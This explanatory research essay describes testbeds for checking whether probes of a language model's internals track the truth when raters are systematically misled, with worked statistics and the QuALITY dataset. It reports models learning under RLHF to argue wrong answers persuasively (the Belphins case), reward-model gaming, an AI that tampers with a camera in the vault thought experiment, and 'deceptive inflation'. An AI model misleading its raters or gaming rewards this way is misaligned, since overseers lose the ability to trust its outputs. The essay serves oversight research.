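# Building testbeds where ground truth is known but raters are systematically misled

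## Why test a model's internal signals against misled raters

Developers commonly train language models on human judgment. People mark which of a model's outputs are good or correct, and training makes outputs like the approved ones more frequent. If the raters repeatedly make the same mistake, the model can learn it. One proposed remedy is to read the answer from the model's internal state, which may track the truth even when the model's output and its human raters are both wrong. Testing that idea requires a testbed, which is a set of tasks where the researchers know the right answers and the people or programs rating the model make predictable errors.

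*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a model misled a rater. The rater had three minutes to check the model's answer to a question about a long story, which was whether the Belphins, who govern Earth, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but the model answered that they were aliens and argued the point at length, using fragments of the text about coming from beyond the stars and claiming that they breathe a different air. The rater accepted the answer, commenting that the model "provides the evidence needed". An earlier version of the model had given the same wrong answer with a clumsier quotation, and the rater in that case noticed that the quotation did not support it.

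The model went through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between the two versions. In RLHF, developers collect human ratings of a model's outputs and train a separate reward model to predict those ratings, because having people rate every output would cost too much. They then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Whether an output is correct, whether a person thinks it is correct, and how the reward model scores it can all differ. In the Belphins case, the reward model was trained on earlier human judgments, and the three-minute rater only evaluated the result afterwards. But the same kind of mistake can also affect training. If confident quotation misleads raters, a reward model trained on their ratings will score it highly, and the next round of training will reward it.

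This can also happen when the judge is an AI. According to a survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model trained against an AI judge that has no reference answer can become more persuasive on the questions it gets wrong while its accuracy stays the same, and the effect can carry over to judges from other model families.

We can call the Belphins answer wrong only because three to five readers, working without a time limit, had already chosen the correct option for each question in the dataset. An answer that experimenters treat as true in this way is called a gold label. They can score the rater, the model, and any third source of judgment against it.

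The third source is an internal signal, a score read from the model's internal state or from the probabilities it assigns to words, rather than from the answer it states. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations (the numbers its layers compute while processing a text) and returns a score for some property, such as whether a statement is true. There is some reason to expect these signals to be useful. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can estimate how likely their own answers are to be right, and that researchers have found truth-related directions in activations without using any labels. *Features as Rewards* (2026) goes further and uses internal features as a training reward. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) points out that a signal no more accurate than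 the raters is still useful if it makes different mistakes.

### The truth, or what the rater would say

Unfortunately, there is good reason to expect the same mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain it with an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show under each plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the camera can produce as good a video as one that stops a thief. But to predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering that produces it. So the developers add a reporter, an extra output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on cases that people have labelled.

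This training could produce two different reporters. What the report calls the direct translator converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms and states what happened. The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude and states that. A probe trained on raters' labels is a small reporter with the same risk, because it may find the model's representation of what people believe instead of its representation of the truth.

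The direct translator and the human simulator can be told apart only on questions where their outputs differ. For a yes-or-no question, let *y* be the true answer and *h* the answer the rater would be expected to give. The direct translator outputs *y* and the human simulator outputs *h*. Training compares each output with the label the rater actually gave.

If the raters are always right, *h* equals *y* on every item, and both reporters match every label. More data of the same kind will not help distinguish the reporters, because their answers never differ.

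Now let the raters slip at random, on 10% of items, with nothing in the question to show when. The best prediction of a rater's answer is then still the true one, so the human simulator also outputs *y*. Both reporters miss the same 10% of labels and agree with each other everywhere. (A large network might memorise the individual slips, but that would tell it nothing about new questions.)

Finally, suppose the raters are wrong on 10% of items according to a rule, such as accepting any wrong answer backed by a quotation. The human simulator learns the rule and matches every label, while the direct translator disagrees with the 10% of labels that are wrong, so training favours the simulator. But if an experimenter scores both against gold labels on the items the raters got wrong, the translator gets every item right and the simulator gets none. Systematic rater errors push a readout towards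 predicting the raters' labels instead of the truth, and an experimenter can detect this only on the items where those errors occur.

In ordinary training, too, the pattern in the errors matters more than their number. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of training with automatic checkers in place of human raters. They call an error random if, given whether the response is correct, nothing else about the question or response predicts it. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. In one experiment they report, flipping the rewards for 40% of the training questions lowered a model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.85% to 72.02%. In another, a checker that wrongly rewarded responses for the keyword "python" lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Random error is not always so harmless, since a different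 model collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, and results from automatic checkers may not carry over to human raters.

Christiano and colleagues set rater mistakes aside because they thought developers had promising ways to remove or tolerate them, such as penalising only answers that a person confidently judges wrong, or training an AI critic to point out how a judgment might be mistaken. They saw a deeper obstacle in the tie between the two reporters on perfect data. They may be right, but they also estimate that if an honest reporter takes 10,000 examples to train, the process can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. In the Belphins study, readers deliberately limited to three minutes misjudged about four in ten answers even before RLHF.

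*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that gives feedback on behaviour alone is certain to produce a model that reports its beliefs honestly, even when all the feedback is correct. Such a strategy might still work most of the time, but it may instead produce a model that simulates the evaluation. In the paper's example, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers' feedback cannot depend on whether the sun shone, though the model may be able to infer it. The theorem does not cover methods that read the model's internal state, so whether a probe does better has to be tested by experiment.

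### What a testbed needs

The experiment must be able to distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. This has four requirements, each difficult to meet: gold labels that do not depend on the raters, raters who make systematic errors, a model that represents the right answer internally, and a signal built without the gold labels.

If the answer key comes from the raters, or from people who share their mistakes, a direct translator is marked wrong when it correctly disagrees with them. The need for an independent key rules out the questions researchers would most like to test, the ones that experts themselves struggle to answer. Mallen and colleagues note that experiments on such questions are impractical because there would be nothing to measure progress against. Researchers therefore choose tasks that someone can answer reliably, and put the raters at a disadvantage. Keys also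 vary in how independent they are of the raters. Untimed readers have more time than timed ones but share their weaknesses as readers, whereas unit tests (small programs that run a piece of code and check its output) fail in different ways. Even a standard key can contain errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

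The raters' mistakes must follow a pattern that a learner could pick up. Mallen and colleagues, who use rules in place of people, deliberately avoided flipping labels at random. Their rule for addition accepts a sum when its first digit is one too high, so 27 + 45 = 82 counts as true and 72 as false. Another of their rules decides whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not" and "never", a pattern that earlier researchers had found in human annotation. Either rule can separate the two reporters. The negation rule more likely resembles a mistake that people make, which matters a good deal when applying a result to human raters.

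The model's internal state must distinguish right answers from wrong ones on the items tested. Otherwise a failed probe is uninformative, because the probe may be bad or there may have been nothing to find. The study that supplied the Belphins may not meet this condition. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed its code and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that major bugs may account for much of the result. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the stories average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) but the code cut them to 482 during training, so for most questions the model could not have worked out the answer. The original researchers replied that such cuts are common in training software. They also defended withholding the story from the reward model as a fair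 imitation of people with no time to read. Both replies concern how realistic the training was, but a model that learned to argue without most of the story is still poorly suited to tests for hidden knowledge. The Belphins remain a good example of a misled rater, but they are weak evidence that the model internally distinguished the right answer from the wrong one.

A knowledge check guards against this. The experimenter trains a probe on the model's internal signals using gold labels, then tests it on fresh items to see whether the right answer can be read from those signals.

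That probe cannot be the remedy being tested, because outside the laboratory nobody has gold labels for the questions where raters fail. The signal has to come from what a developer would have, which means the raters' own labels, perhaps only those on easy questions that people can verify, or some regularity that needs no labels. Contrast-consistent search, one of the methods Mallen and colleagues try, relies on such a regularity. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to one. Gold labels can still leak in, because the method does not determine which end of that direction means "true", and somebody must decide. This choice matters. Mallen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that some probes with entirely random weights score well once labelled examples are used to decide which end means "true".

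### Sandwiching

Much of this design comes from sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the vault report, proposed in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the roles and tried a simple version with exam questions and timed reading. In sandwiching, the model's ability at some task falls between that of non-experts and that of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the non-experts did.

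Medical advice is the standard illustration. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, along with a lot of outdated or debunked material. People with no medical training would try to get it to give only sound advice, without consulting a doctor or the literature. If they believed they had succeeded, doctors could then check whether they were right. The non-experts represent all of us facing a system that knows more than we do, and the doctors provide the answer key we would lack. When a task already has an answer key, Bowman and colleagues use it instead of experts, which makes the experiment much cheaper.

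Sandwiching was meant for testing ways of helping non-experts. To test an internal signal, an experimenter keeps the same setup but leaves the non-experts' mistakes in place, then checks whether the signal matches their judgments or the experts'. However the setup is refined, it still requires someone who is better than the model, so its results apply only by analogy to systems that surpass every expert.

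There are several ways to keep a rater below the model, and the choice largely decides where the gold labels come from.

| How the rater is misled | What this looks like | Usual source of gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Less time | A reader has minutes for a long story | Readers without a time limit |
| Less information | A judge sees the answer and the argument, but not the full text | People who read the full text |
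| Less knowledge | A layperson judges specialist exam questions | The exam's answer key, or experts |
| Hidden flaws | A reviewer checks a program that contains a bug | Unit tests, or a record of errors planted on purpose |
| Persuasion | A model or person argues well for a wrong answer | The answer key of an existing dataset |
| Simulation | A rule or a weaker model produces wrong labels in place of people | The computed answer, or the dataset's original labels |

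## How to score an internal signal against raters and known answers

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 yes-or-no items, each asking whether a model's output is correct. Every item has a gold label, a verdict from the raters and an internal signal. The signal is a score, so the researcher first uses separate items to pick the cutoff above which it counts as a yes. The raters are wrong on 200 items. The signal is right on 150 of those 200 and on 720 of the other 800.

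| | Signal right | Signal wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Raters wrong | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The signal's accuracy is 87% and the raters' is 80%. On the 770 yes-or-no items where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so the seven-point gap comes entirely from the other 230 items, the disagreement set. There the signal is right 150 times (65%) and the raters 80 times. These counts assume the gold labels are correct, and a wrong gold label in the disagreement set would credit the wrong side.

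Luck could account for some of that lead. If the signal and the raters were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, and each side would be right on about 115. McNemar's test measures how far a result departs from this even split. With *b* items where only the signal is right and *c* where only the raters are, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (150 − 80)² / 230 ≈ 21.3

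Between equally accurate judges, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about one time in twenty and exceeds 21 only a few times in a million.

With 200 items in the same proportions, the accuracies are still 87% and 80%, but there are only 46 disagreements. The signal is right on 30 of them and the raters on 16, which gives a statistic of about 4.3, just above the usual threshold of 3.84. A common correction for small samples subtracts one from the difference before squaring, which lowers the statistic to 3.7, below the threshold. The test also assumes that the items are independent. If the 1,000 items were 200 questions with five answers each, and a rater who misread a question misjudged all five, the evidence would be closer in strength to that from the 200-item sample.

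### Shared and separate mistakes

Two judges can be equally accurate and fail on entirely different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to compare people with image-recognition networks. It captures how often two judges are right together or wrong together, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

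Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong. In the example, the observed agreement is (720 + 50) / 1,000 = 0.77. If the errors were independent, both would be right with probability 0.80 × 0.87 and both wrong with probability 0.20 × 0.13, for an expected agreement of 0.722. So κ is (0.77 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722), or about 0.17. A κ of 0 means the errors are independent, and a κ of 1 means they fall on exactly the same items. The errors coincide on 50 items here, compared with an expected 26 if they were independent.

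*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more concrete interpretation of κ. It models one judge as copying the other's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of items and succeeding or failing independently on the rest. When the two judges are equally accurate, κ equals that fraction. With the paper's correction for unequal accuracies, the fraction in the example is 15%.

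Unequal accuracies also limit how high κ can go. Even if the raters were also wrong on all 130 items the signal got wrong, κ would reach only 0.75. κ is also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 items. In the example, the interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.24 with 1,000 items, and from 0.01 to 0.33 with 200. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample of the same size from the items, with replacement, and recomputing κ each time.

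A low κ alone doesn't show that a signal is good, because a coin flip and a signal that is always right both have a κ of about 0 with the raters. A low κ becomes valuable when the signal is also reasonably accurate, even if it is no more accurate than the raters.

Suppose the signal and the raters are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 items. If they are wrong on the same 200, they never disagree and the signal adds nothing. If their errors are independent, they share only 40. They then disagree on 320 items, with each right on 160, and McNemar's statistic is zero. Yet if a developer pays an expert to settle those 320 items, this corrects 160 of the raters' 200 errors and raises the accuracy of the labels from 80% to 96%. Checking 320 items at random would correct only about 64 errors. The labels on which the signal and raters agree are also more reliable than the raters' labels overall, since 6%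 are wrong instead of 20%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related benefit in training. In each of 12 pairs of models, they trained the stronger model on labels from the weaker one, and the stronger model gained more on tasks where the two differed more. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which is a problem when one model is the rater and another is the source of the signal.

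Reading a model's internals also doesn't make its mistakes more independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared pairs of models on the same claims, using both their answers and probes of their internals, across 15 models and five datasets. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims when judged by their answers, and 9.1% when judged by their probes. The paper splits these shared errors into the overlap expected by chance from the two error rates and the excess due to correlation (26 and 24 items in the example above). The chance overlap was 9.3% for answers and 5.4% for probes, while the excess was nearly the same, at 4.0% and 3.7%, so the probes shared fewer errors because they made fewer errors. The study compared models only with one another. A probe's mistakes might overlap less with people's mistakes, but a testbed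 has to measure that.

### The selection trap

Testing only on items the raters got wrong exaggerates the signal's advantage over the raters. In the example, this leaves 200 items, on which the raters score 0% by construction and the signal scores 75%. It excludes the 80 items that the signal got wrong and the raters got right. On the remaining 200, random guessing would score 50%, and a rule that always contradicts the raters would score 100%, although it would be right on only 20% of the full set.

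Selected items can still show whether a probe tracks the truth or false labels. Mallen and colleagues, for instance, report some results only for items where the true labels differ from their deliberately false ones. On those items, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe follows the truth, and 0 means that it follows the false labels. This score does not show whether replacing the raters with the probe would be an improvement.

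Whether to replace the raters with the signal depends on how often the raters fail. The signal is right on 75% of the items the raters get wrong and 90% of those they get right. If the raters failed on only 5% of items in ordinary use, they would be 95% accurate and the signal about 89%, so replacing them would lower accuracy. At these rates, the signal is more accurate than the raters only when the raters fail on more than about 12% of items. Testbeds tend to collect material that raters find hard, which makes replacing the raters look better than it would be elsewhere.

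A milder form of the trap appears when gold labels are expensive. Suppose the researcher can afford to check only half of the 230 disagreements and a tenth of the 770 agreements, 192 items in all. With average luck the signal is right on 75 of the 115 disagreements, and both are right on 72 of the 77 agreements. Pooling the checked items gives the signal 77% and the raters 58%, a gap of 18 points instead of seven. Statisticians call this verification bias. The remedy is to sample at random within each group and weight the groups by their true sizes, which restores the right figure for the signal:

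0.23 × (75/115) + 0.77 × (72/77) = 0.87

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to answers grouped by a model's stated confidence. The method works even if that confidence is poorly calibrated. In simulated audits of 200 answers, the estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points when they checked the same number of answers from each group, and by 2.5 points when they checked each group in proportion to its size.

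A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether raters accept wrong outputs or reject correct ones. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 outputs are correct and 300 are wrong, and in all 200 rater errors the raters accept a wrong output. The raters are still 80% accurate, but their false positive rate is 67%. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in AI judges. Most recognised correct answers well, but several also accepted many wrong ones. These errors are especially harmful in RLHF because they lead training to reward wrong outputs.

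### Three ways to build the signal

The most direct way to build a signal is to train a probe on the raters' own verdicts. A probe that perfectly learned the pattern in their errors would match the raters on all 1,000 items, with an accuracy of 80%, a κ of 1 and an empty disagreement set. But models trained on flawed labels do not always copy the errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models on labels from much smaller ones, and the large models consistently became more accurate than the small ones. The researchers think this happens because a large model already has a good representation of the task, so the labels only need to draw it out.

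They also explain why this may be too optimistic. A large model may have no ready-made features for predicting a small model's mistakes, so those mistakes take some effort to imitate. Future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make human raters' mistakes easier to imitate.

A second approach is to train only on easy items, where people can verify the labels. This removes the raters' errors from the training data, but the direct translator and the human simulator again fit that data equally well. The probe may not track the truth on items that are hard for the raters, so the experimenter has to test it on those too.

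Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a large jump of this kind in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe on claims that one number is larger than another, then used it to separate safe computer commands from malicious ones. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but only 0.67 on a model with 8 billion. A method that used no labels scored higher on the smaller model, at 0.75, when its training examples were half safe and half malicious.

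Methods that use no labels, such as contrast-consistent search, cannot learn to copy the raters' verdicts. But the pattern they look for may come from a feature other than truth. Canavan and colleagues gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a random solution usually lowered it by less than five. In another test, nearly every method sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. Both tests also affected the probe trained on easy items. The result for the agreeing character matters most here, because a rater's opinion is the same kind of feature.

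A researcher can use the raters only to decide which end of an unlabelled method's scale means "true". In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), AI agents trying to train a strong model from a weak model's labels chose the end that agreed with most of the weak labels. In the 1,000-item example, the signal agrees with the raters on 770 items and its reverse agrees on 230, so this rule picks the right end. It would fail if the raters were wrong so often that the reversed signal agreed with them more.

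### Baselines

An accuracy of 87% may be unrelated to the model's hidden knowledge, so the researcher needs to know what simpler methods would score on the same items.

The simplest comparison is to ask the model and take its stated answer. If that is also 87% accurate, the probe is unnecessary. The comparison is fair only if both methods answer yes about equally often, because a method that accepts nearly everything will accept nearly every false claim. Before Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the cutoffs, two models' answers both accepted 30.2% of the false claims. Afterwards, they both accepted 13.3%. Much of the probes' apparent advantage came from the models' tendency to answer yes.

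Another baseline is a text classifier trained on the same labels as the probe but without access to the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a standard version, which turns each text into word counts, gives less weight to words that appear in most texts, and fits the same kind of classifier as the probe to those counts. The paper also tests classifiers that use short strings of characters or only the length of the text. If such a classifier does as well as the probe, the probe may be picking up wording instead of anything the model has computed.

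In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) treats a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats the best text baseline. Kazei trained probes to predict whether small models would answer factual questions correctly. On one model, the probe's advantage was about three percentage points or less, within the noise. On another, tested with different question sets, it was 21 to 25 points. Small positive margins deserve some suspicion because Kazei took the best of 29 layers for the first model's probe but the best of only four text baselines, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Other probes clearly beat text baselines, such as the one in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which did significantly better than a classifier based on word statistics.

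Simple shortcuts can survive even when the designers look for them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues balanced the true and false labels in their programming test at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty would not predict the label. Their AI agents found that they could group the programs by which model had written them and learn which groups were usually right. In the mathematics test, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. Neither shortcut used the weak labels or the strong model's knowledge. A researcher building a testbed would do well to have someone search it for such shortcuts before drawing conclusions about probes.

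The last baseline is a random probe, since even untrained weights can score well once labelled examples are used to decide which end of the probe's scale means "true". Mallen and colleagues scored ten million random probes, which gives a distribution to compare a trained probe against.

### The knowledge check and the gap recovered

Suppose the signal had been right on only 100 of the 200 items that the raters got wrong, no better than chance. If the knowledge check, a probe trained on gold labels, scores 95% on new items of the same kind, the model's activations contained the answer and the method missed it. If the gold-trained probe also scores 50%, we can learn little about the method from its failure.

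The check must cover the items where the raters fail. A gold-trained probe that scored 90% on the 800 easier items and 50% on the other 200 would score 82% overall, but it would do no better than chance on the items where the raters need help. Mallen and colleagues trained models to give false answers in certain contexts, and a gold-trained probe did almost as well in those contexts (AUROC 0.862) as elsewhere (0.867).

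Neither a probe's success nor its failure is conclusive. With enough gold labels, a classifier may learn the task from the wording, so the text baseline also needs a version trained on gold labels. A simple probe can also miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form or in another layer.

The gold-trained probe also provides a ceiling for the signal's score. Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR, as

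PGR = (signal's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In their study, the floor was the weak model's accuracy, the ceiling was the strong model's accuracy when trained on gold labels, and the score being compared with them was the strong model's accuracy when trained on weak labels. In the example, the floor is the raters' 80% and the signal scores 87%. If a gold-trained probe scores 94%, the signal's PGR is (87 − 80) / (94 − 80) = 0.5, so it recovers half of the gap between the raters and the probe. A PGR of 0 means the signal is no better than the raters, and a negative PGR means it is worse.

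The same PGR can mean different things in different studies. Mallen and colleagues use AUROC instead of accuracy, and their floor is a probe trained on the false labels instead of the raters. PGR also becomes unstable when the floor and ceiling are close. If the gold-trained probe scored 81% in the example, a change of one percentage point in the signal's accuracy would change the PGR by 1.0. On one of Mallen and colleagues' datasets, the floor and ceiling were nearly identical, and one probing method had a PGR of −23.8.

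A high PGR may not carry over to other models either. On a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reached a PGR of 0.23 with their best hand-tuned method, and their AI agents reached 0.97. They then tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with their company's training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they only asked it to choose between A and B in a single token.

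## Readers with too little time or too little of the text

The question about the Belphins comes from a large set of multiple-choice questions on long texts, which Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) introduced in *QuALITY*. They wanted to test whether language models could understand a whole document, so they needed questions that people could not answer by skimming, and they paid people to skim to identify these. As a result, readers in a hurry and readers with unlimited time have answered the same questions.

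### Fast and slow readers of the same text

The 381 texts are mostly science fiction stories, with some magazine articles and other non-fiction. None is longer than about 6,000 words. The questions came from 22 freelance writers, most with a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text in full, and each wrote ten questions about it with four options. They earned a bonus for every question that careful readers could answer but most hurried readers could not.

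Both sets of readers came from the same pool of 45 online workers who had passed a reading test. In the timed task, a worker read the question and options with no time limit, then pressed a button to reveal the text. They had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords. The text then disappeared, and they had five more seconds to choose an answer. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer. In the untimed task, workers read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it.

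Pang and colleagues set the gold label to the majority choice among the untimed readers' answers and the writer's own. They dropped questions that had no majority or that most untimed readers did not find clear and answerable, which left 6,737 of the original 7,620.

| | Timed readers | Untimed readers |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the text | 40 seconds per question | No limit (about 50 to 60 minutes for 20 questions) |
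| Answers per question | 5 | 3 or 5 |
| Individual answers matching the gold label | 48.2% | 91.2% |

The 91.2% figure is slightly inflated because those readers' own votes helped set the gold labels. As a separate check, Pang and colleagues had three new readers answer each of 367 questions without a time limit. The majority answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of the questions.

A question belongs to the hard subset if at most two of its five timed readers got it right. This covers 3,360 questions, or 49.9% of the dataset. Some of them are probably there by luck, since about 53% of questions would meet the rule even if every timed answer had the same 48.2% chance of being right. The subset's questions are still harder on average, since the new untimed readers matched the gold label on 89.1% of them and 97.0% of the rest. But the questions were selected because their timed answers were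 mostly wrong, so comparing those answers with a probe on the hard subset alone would fall into the selection trap. Researchers who use the subset should collect new timed answers for it.

The full dataset is close to a ready-made testbed. A researcher can give a model the whole text, a question and one of the options, and extract an internal signal for whether the option is correct. The timed readers' choices are the rater labels, and the untimed readers' majority choice is the gold label. The researcher can train one probe on the rater labels and another on the gold labels, then score both against the gold labels on new texts. The second probe checks whether the correct answer can be extracted from the model at all.

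Models are probably accurate enough for this. The best model that Pang and colleagues tried in 2021 scored 55.4%, which is higher than the timed readers scored. But one model given only the questions and options, without the text, scored 43.3%. The wording of the options therefore reveals a good deal about the answers, so a baseline that uses only that wording is essential here. The gold labels for the training and development questions have also been online for years, so a recent model may have memorised some of them.

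### Do hurried readers choose the same wrong answer?

A timed reader who cannot find the answer may guess. An accuracy of 48.2% would result if readers found the answer 31% of the time and otherwise picked one of the four options at random. About 17% of readers would then choose each wrong option and 48% the right one, so the best prediction of a hurried reader's choice would still be the right answer. A human simulator trained on such choices would give the same answers as a direct translator, just as it does with random slips. Even on a question where everybody guessed, 25% would choose each option, so training would not favor a wrong one. The two reporters differ only where hurried readers reliably choose some wrong option more often than the right one.

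Pang and colleagues report how often timed readers were wrong, but not whether they favoured the same wrong option. Some indirect evidence suggests that their wrong answers were scattered. Pang and colleagues asked the untimed readers which wrong option would most tempt someone who had not read closely. These readers agreed only weakly, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.71 for the answers themselves. This suggests that many questions have no single obvious lure. But the untimed readers were guessing what would tempt others, and the timed readers may have behaved differently.

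Pang and colleagues have released all five timed answers for each of the 4,609 training and development questions, so the actual choices could show whether the timed readers' errors are systematic. The simplest check is to take every pair of timed readers who chose a wrong option on the same question and count how often they chose the same one. If wrong choices were spread evenly over the three wrong options, a third of the pairs would match. A much higher share would mean that the errors are at least partly systematic.

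Selecting questions where several readers agreed would not be enough, because if all five readers guessed blindly, three or more would choose the same wrong option on nearly one question in three. Pooling the pairs across thousands of questions avoids this problem, as does showing the selected questions to new timed readers.

Agreement on single questions is also less useful than a rule that holds across questions, because a probe has to predict errors on texts it has not seen. Hurried readers who search for keywords, for example, might choose the option with the greatest share of its words in the text. Pang and colleagues found that this rule gives the right answer only 26.6% of the time, which is about chance. Readers who relied on it would make many mistakes, and a model could predict them. The released answers would show whether readers used the rule.

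### When a time limit does little harm

Time pressure may not mislead raters if the task is easy enough. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used time limits to produce unreliable training data, but at least some of the data turned out better than intended.

Developers often train a model first on written examples of good answers and then on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. Ye and colleagues studied what happens when people do both jobs badly. For the second stage they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They also proposed an alternative, iterative label refinement, which uses the comparisons to improve the written examples. It replaces an example when the rater prefers an answer from the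 model, then trains a new model on the revised set.

Ye and colleagues used small language models in place of people in their simulations. When a small model made the comparisons, DPO improved the larger model little or not at all. On mathematics problems, they also tried an ideal judge that compared answers with the gold labels, and DPO did improve the model when it used that judge's comparisons.

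They then recruited online workers to write answers to 1,000 everyday instructions, with one to two minutes for each answer. In other tasks, workers compared two answers in 30 to 60 seconds. Ye and colleagues collected 1,000 comparisons for each method in each of two rounds, and used the data to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Label refinement again did better than DPO, though DPO with a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model improved the model quickly before levelling off. The results looked most like the simulation with unreliable written answers and reliable comparisons. Ye and colleagues concluded that comparing answers of this sort stays fairly easy even under time pressure.

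That conclusion rests on the shape of the training curves. The comparisons had no gold labels, so nobody measured how many were wrong, and another language model, GPT-4o, graded the trained models. The time limits were also looser than those in QuALITY. Workers had instructions to spend at most a minute on each comparison and a 50-minute limit for the whole survey, whereas the QuALITY readers lost access to the text after 40 seconds. Still, the explanation is plausible, because the effect of a time limit depends on how much a rater has to check. Most people can read two short answers to an everyday request in a minute, but they cannot read a 5,000-token story in 40 seconds.

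One of the written answers also shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of time. A worker asked to explain a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, described a natural forest missing from maps. Ye and colleagues present this as an inaccurate answer that a later worker replaced with a correct one from the model. The original worker probably did not know the term and was not allowed to look anything up, so ten more minutes might not have helped. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their time limits may poorly imitate the errors people make on tasks beyond their ability.

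### Missing information

Raters may miss an answer because they had too little time or because they never received the relevant page. More time can help only in the first case, so researchers can tell the two apart by giving the same raters more time with the same material and seeing which mistakes remain.

Removing text is also more likely than limiting time to produce shared mistakes. Hurried readers may search different parts of a text and miss different things, but removing the same page for everyone leaves them all without the same information. If the remaining pages suggest a wrong answer, most readers may choose it. Wen and colleagues gave their raters three minutes with access to the story, while some studies of debate hide QuALITY passages from the judge altogether.

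QuALITY also shows how a researcher might adjust how much useful information raters get. Many of the models Pang and colleagues tested could read only short inputs, so a search program selected about 300 words from each text. When the program chose words for their similarity to the question, the best score was the 55.4% mentioned above. When it used the correct answer to choose the same amount of text, the best score rose to 78.3% on the development questions. A researcher could give human raters similar excerpts, or excerpts chosen to support a wrong option, while the model being probed reads the whole text.

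Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, set out a formal model of training with raters who see only part of what happened. An agent passes through a sequence of states *s*, which has a true return *G*(*s*), the total reward the rater would assign with full knowledge. The rater sees only observations *o*, such as the lines of a log file. From these the rater forms a belief *B*(*s*′ | *o*), a probability for each sequence *s*′ that might have produced them. The apparent return is the average of the true returns under that belief:

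*A*(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *o*) × *G*(*s*′)

When comparing two sequences, the rater is more likely to prefer the one with the higher apparent return. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything. If comparisons are unlimited and observations depend only on the state, it therefore learns *A* (up to a constant) instead of *G*, and trains the agent to maximise *A*.

Lang and colleagues define two errors for each sequence:

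overestimation = max(0, *A* − *G*)

underestimation = max(0, *G* − *A*)

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its returns and errors are averages over the sequences it produces. Compared with another policy, a policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has more overestimation and a higher apparent return. It shows *overjustification* if it has less underestimation and a lower true return, because the agent gives up real value to make its work visible.

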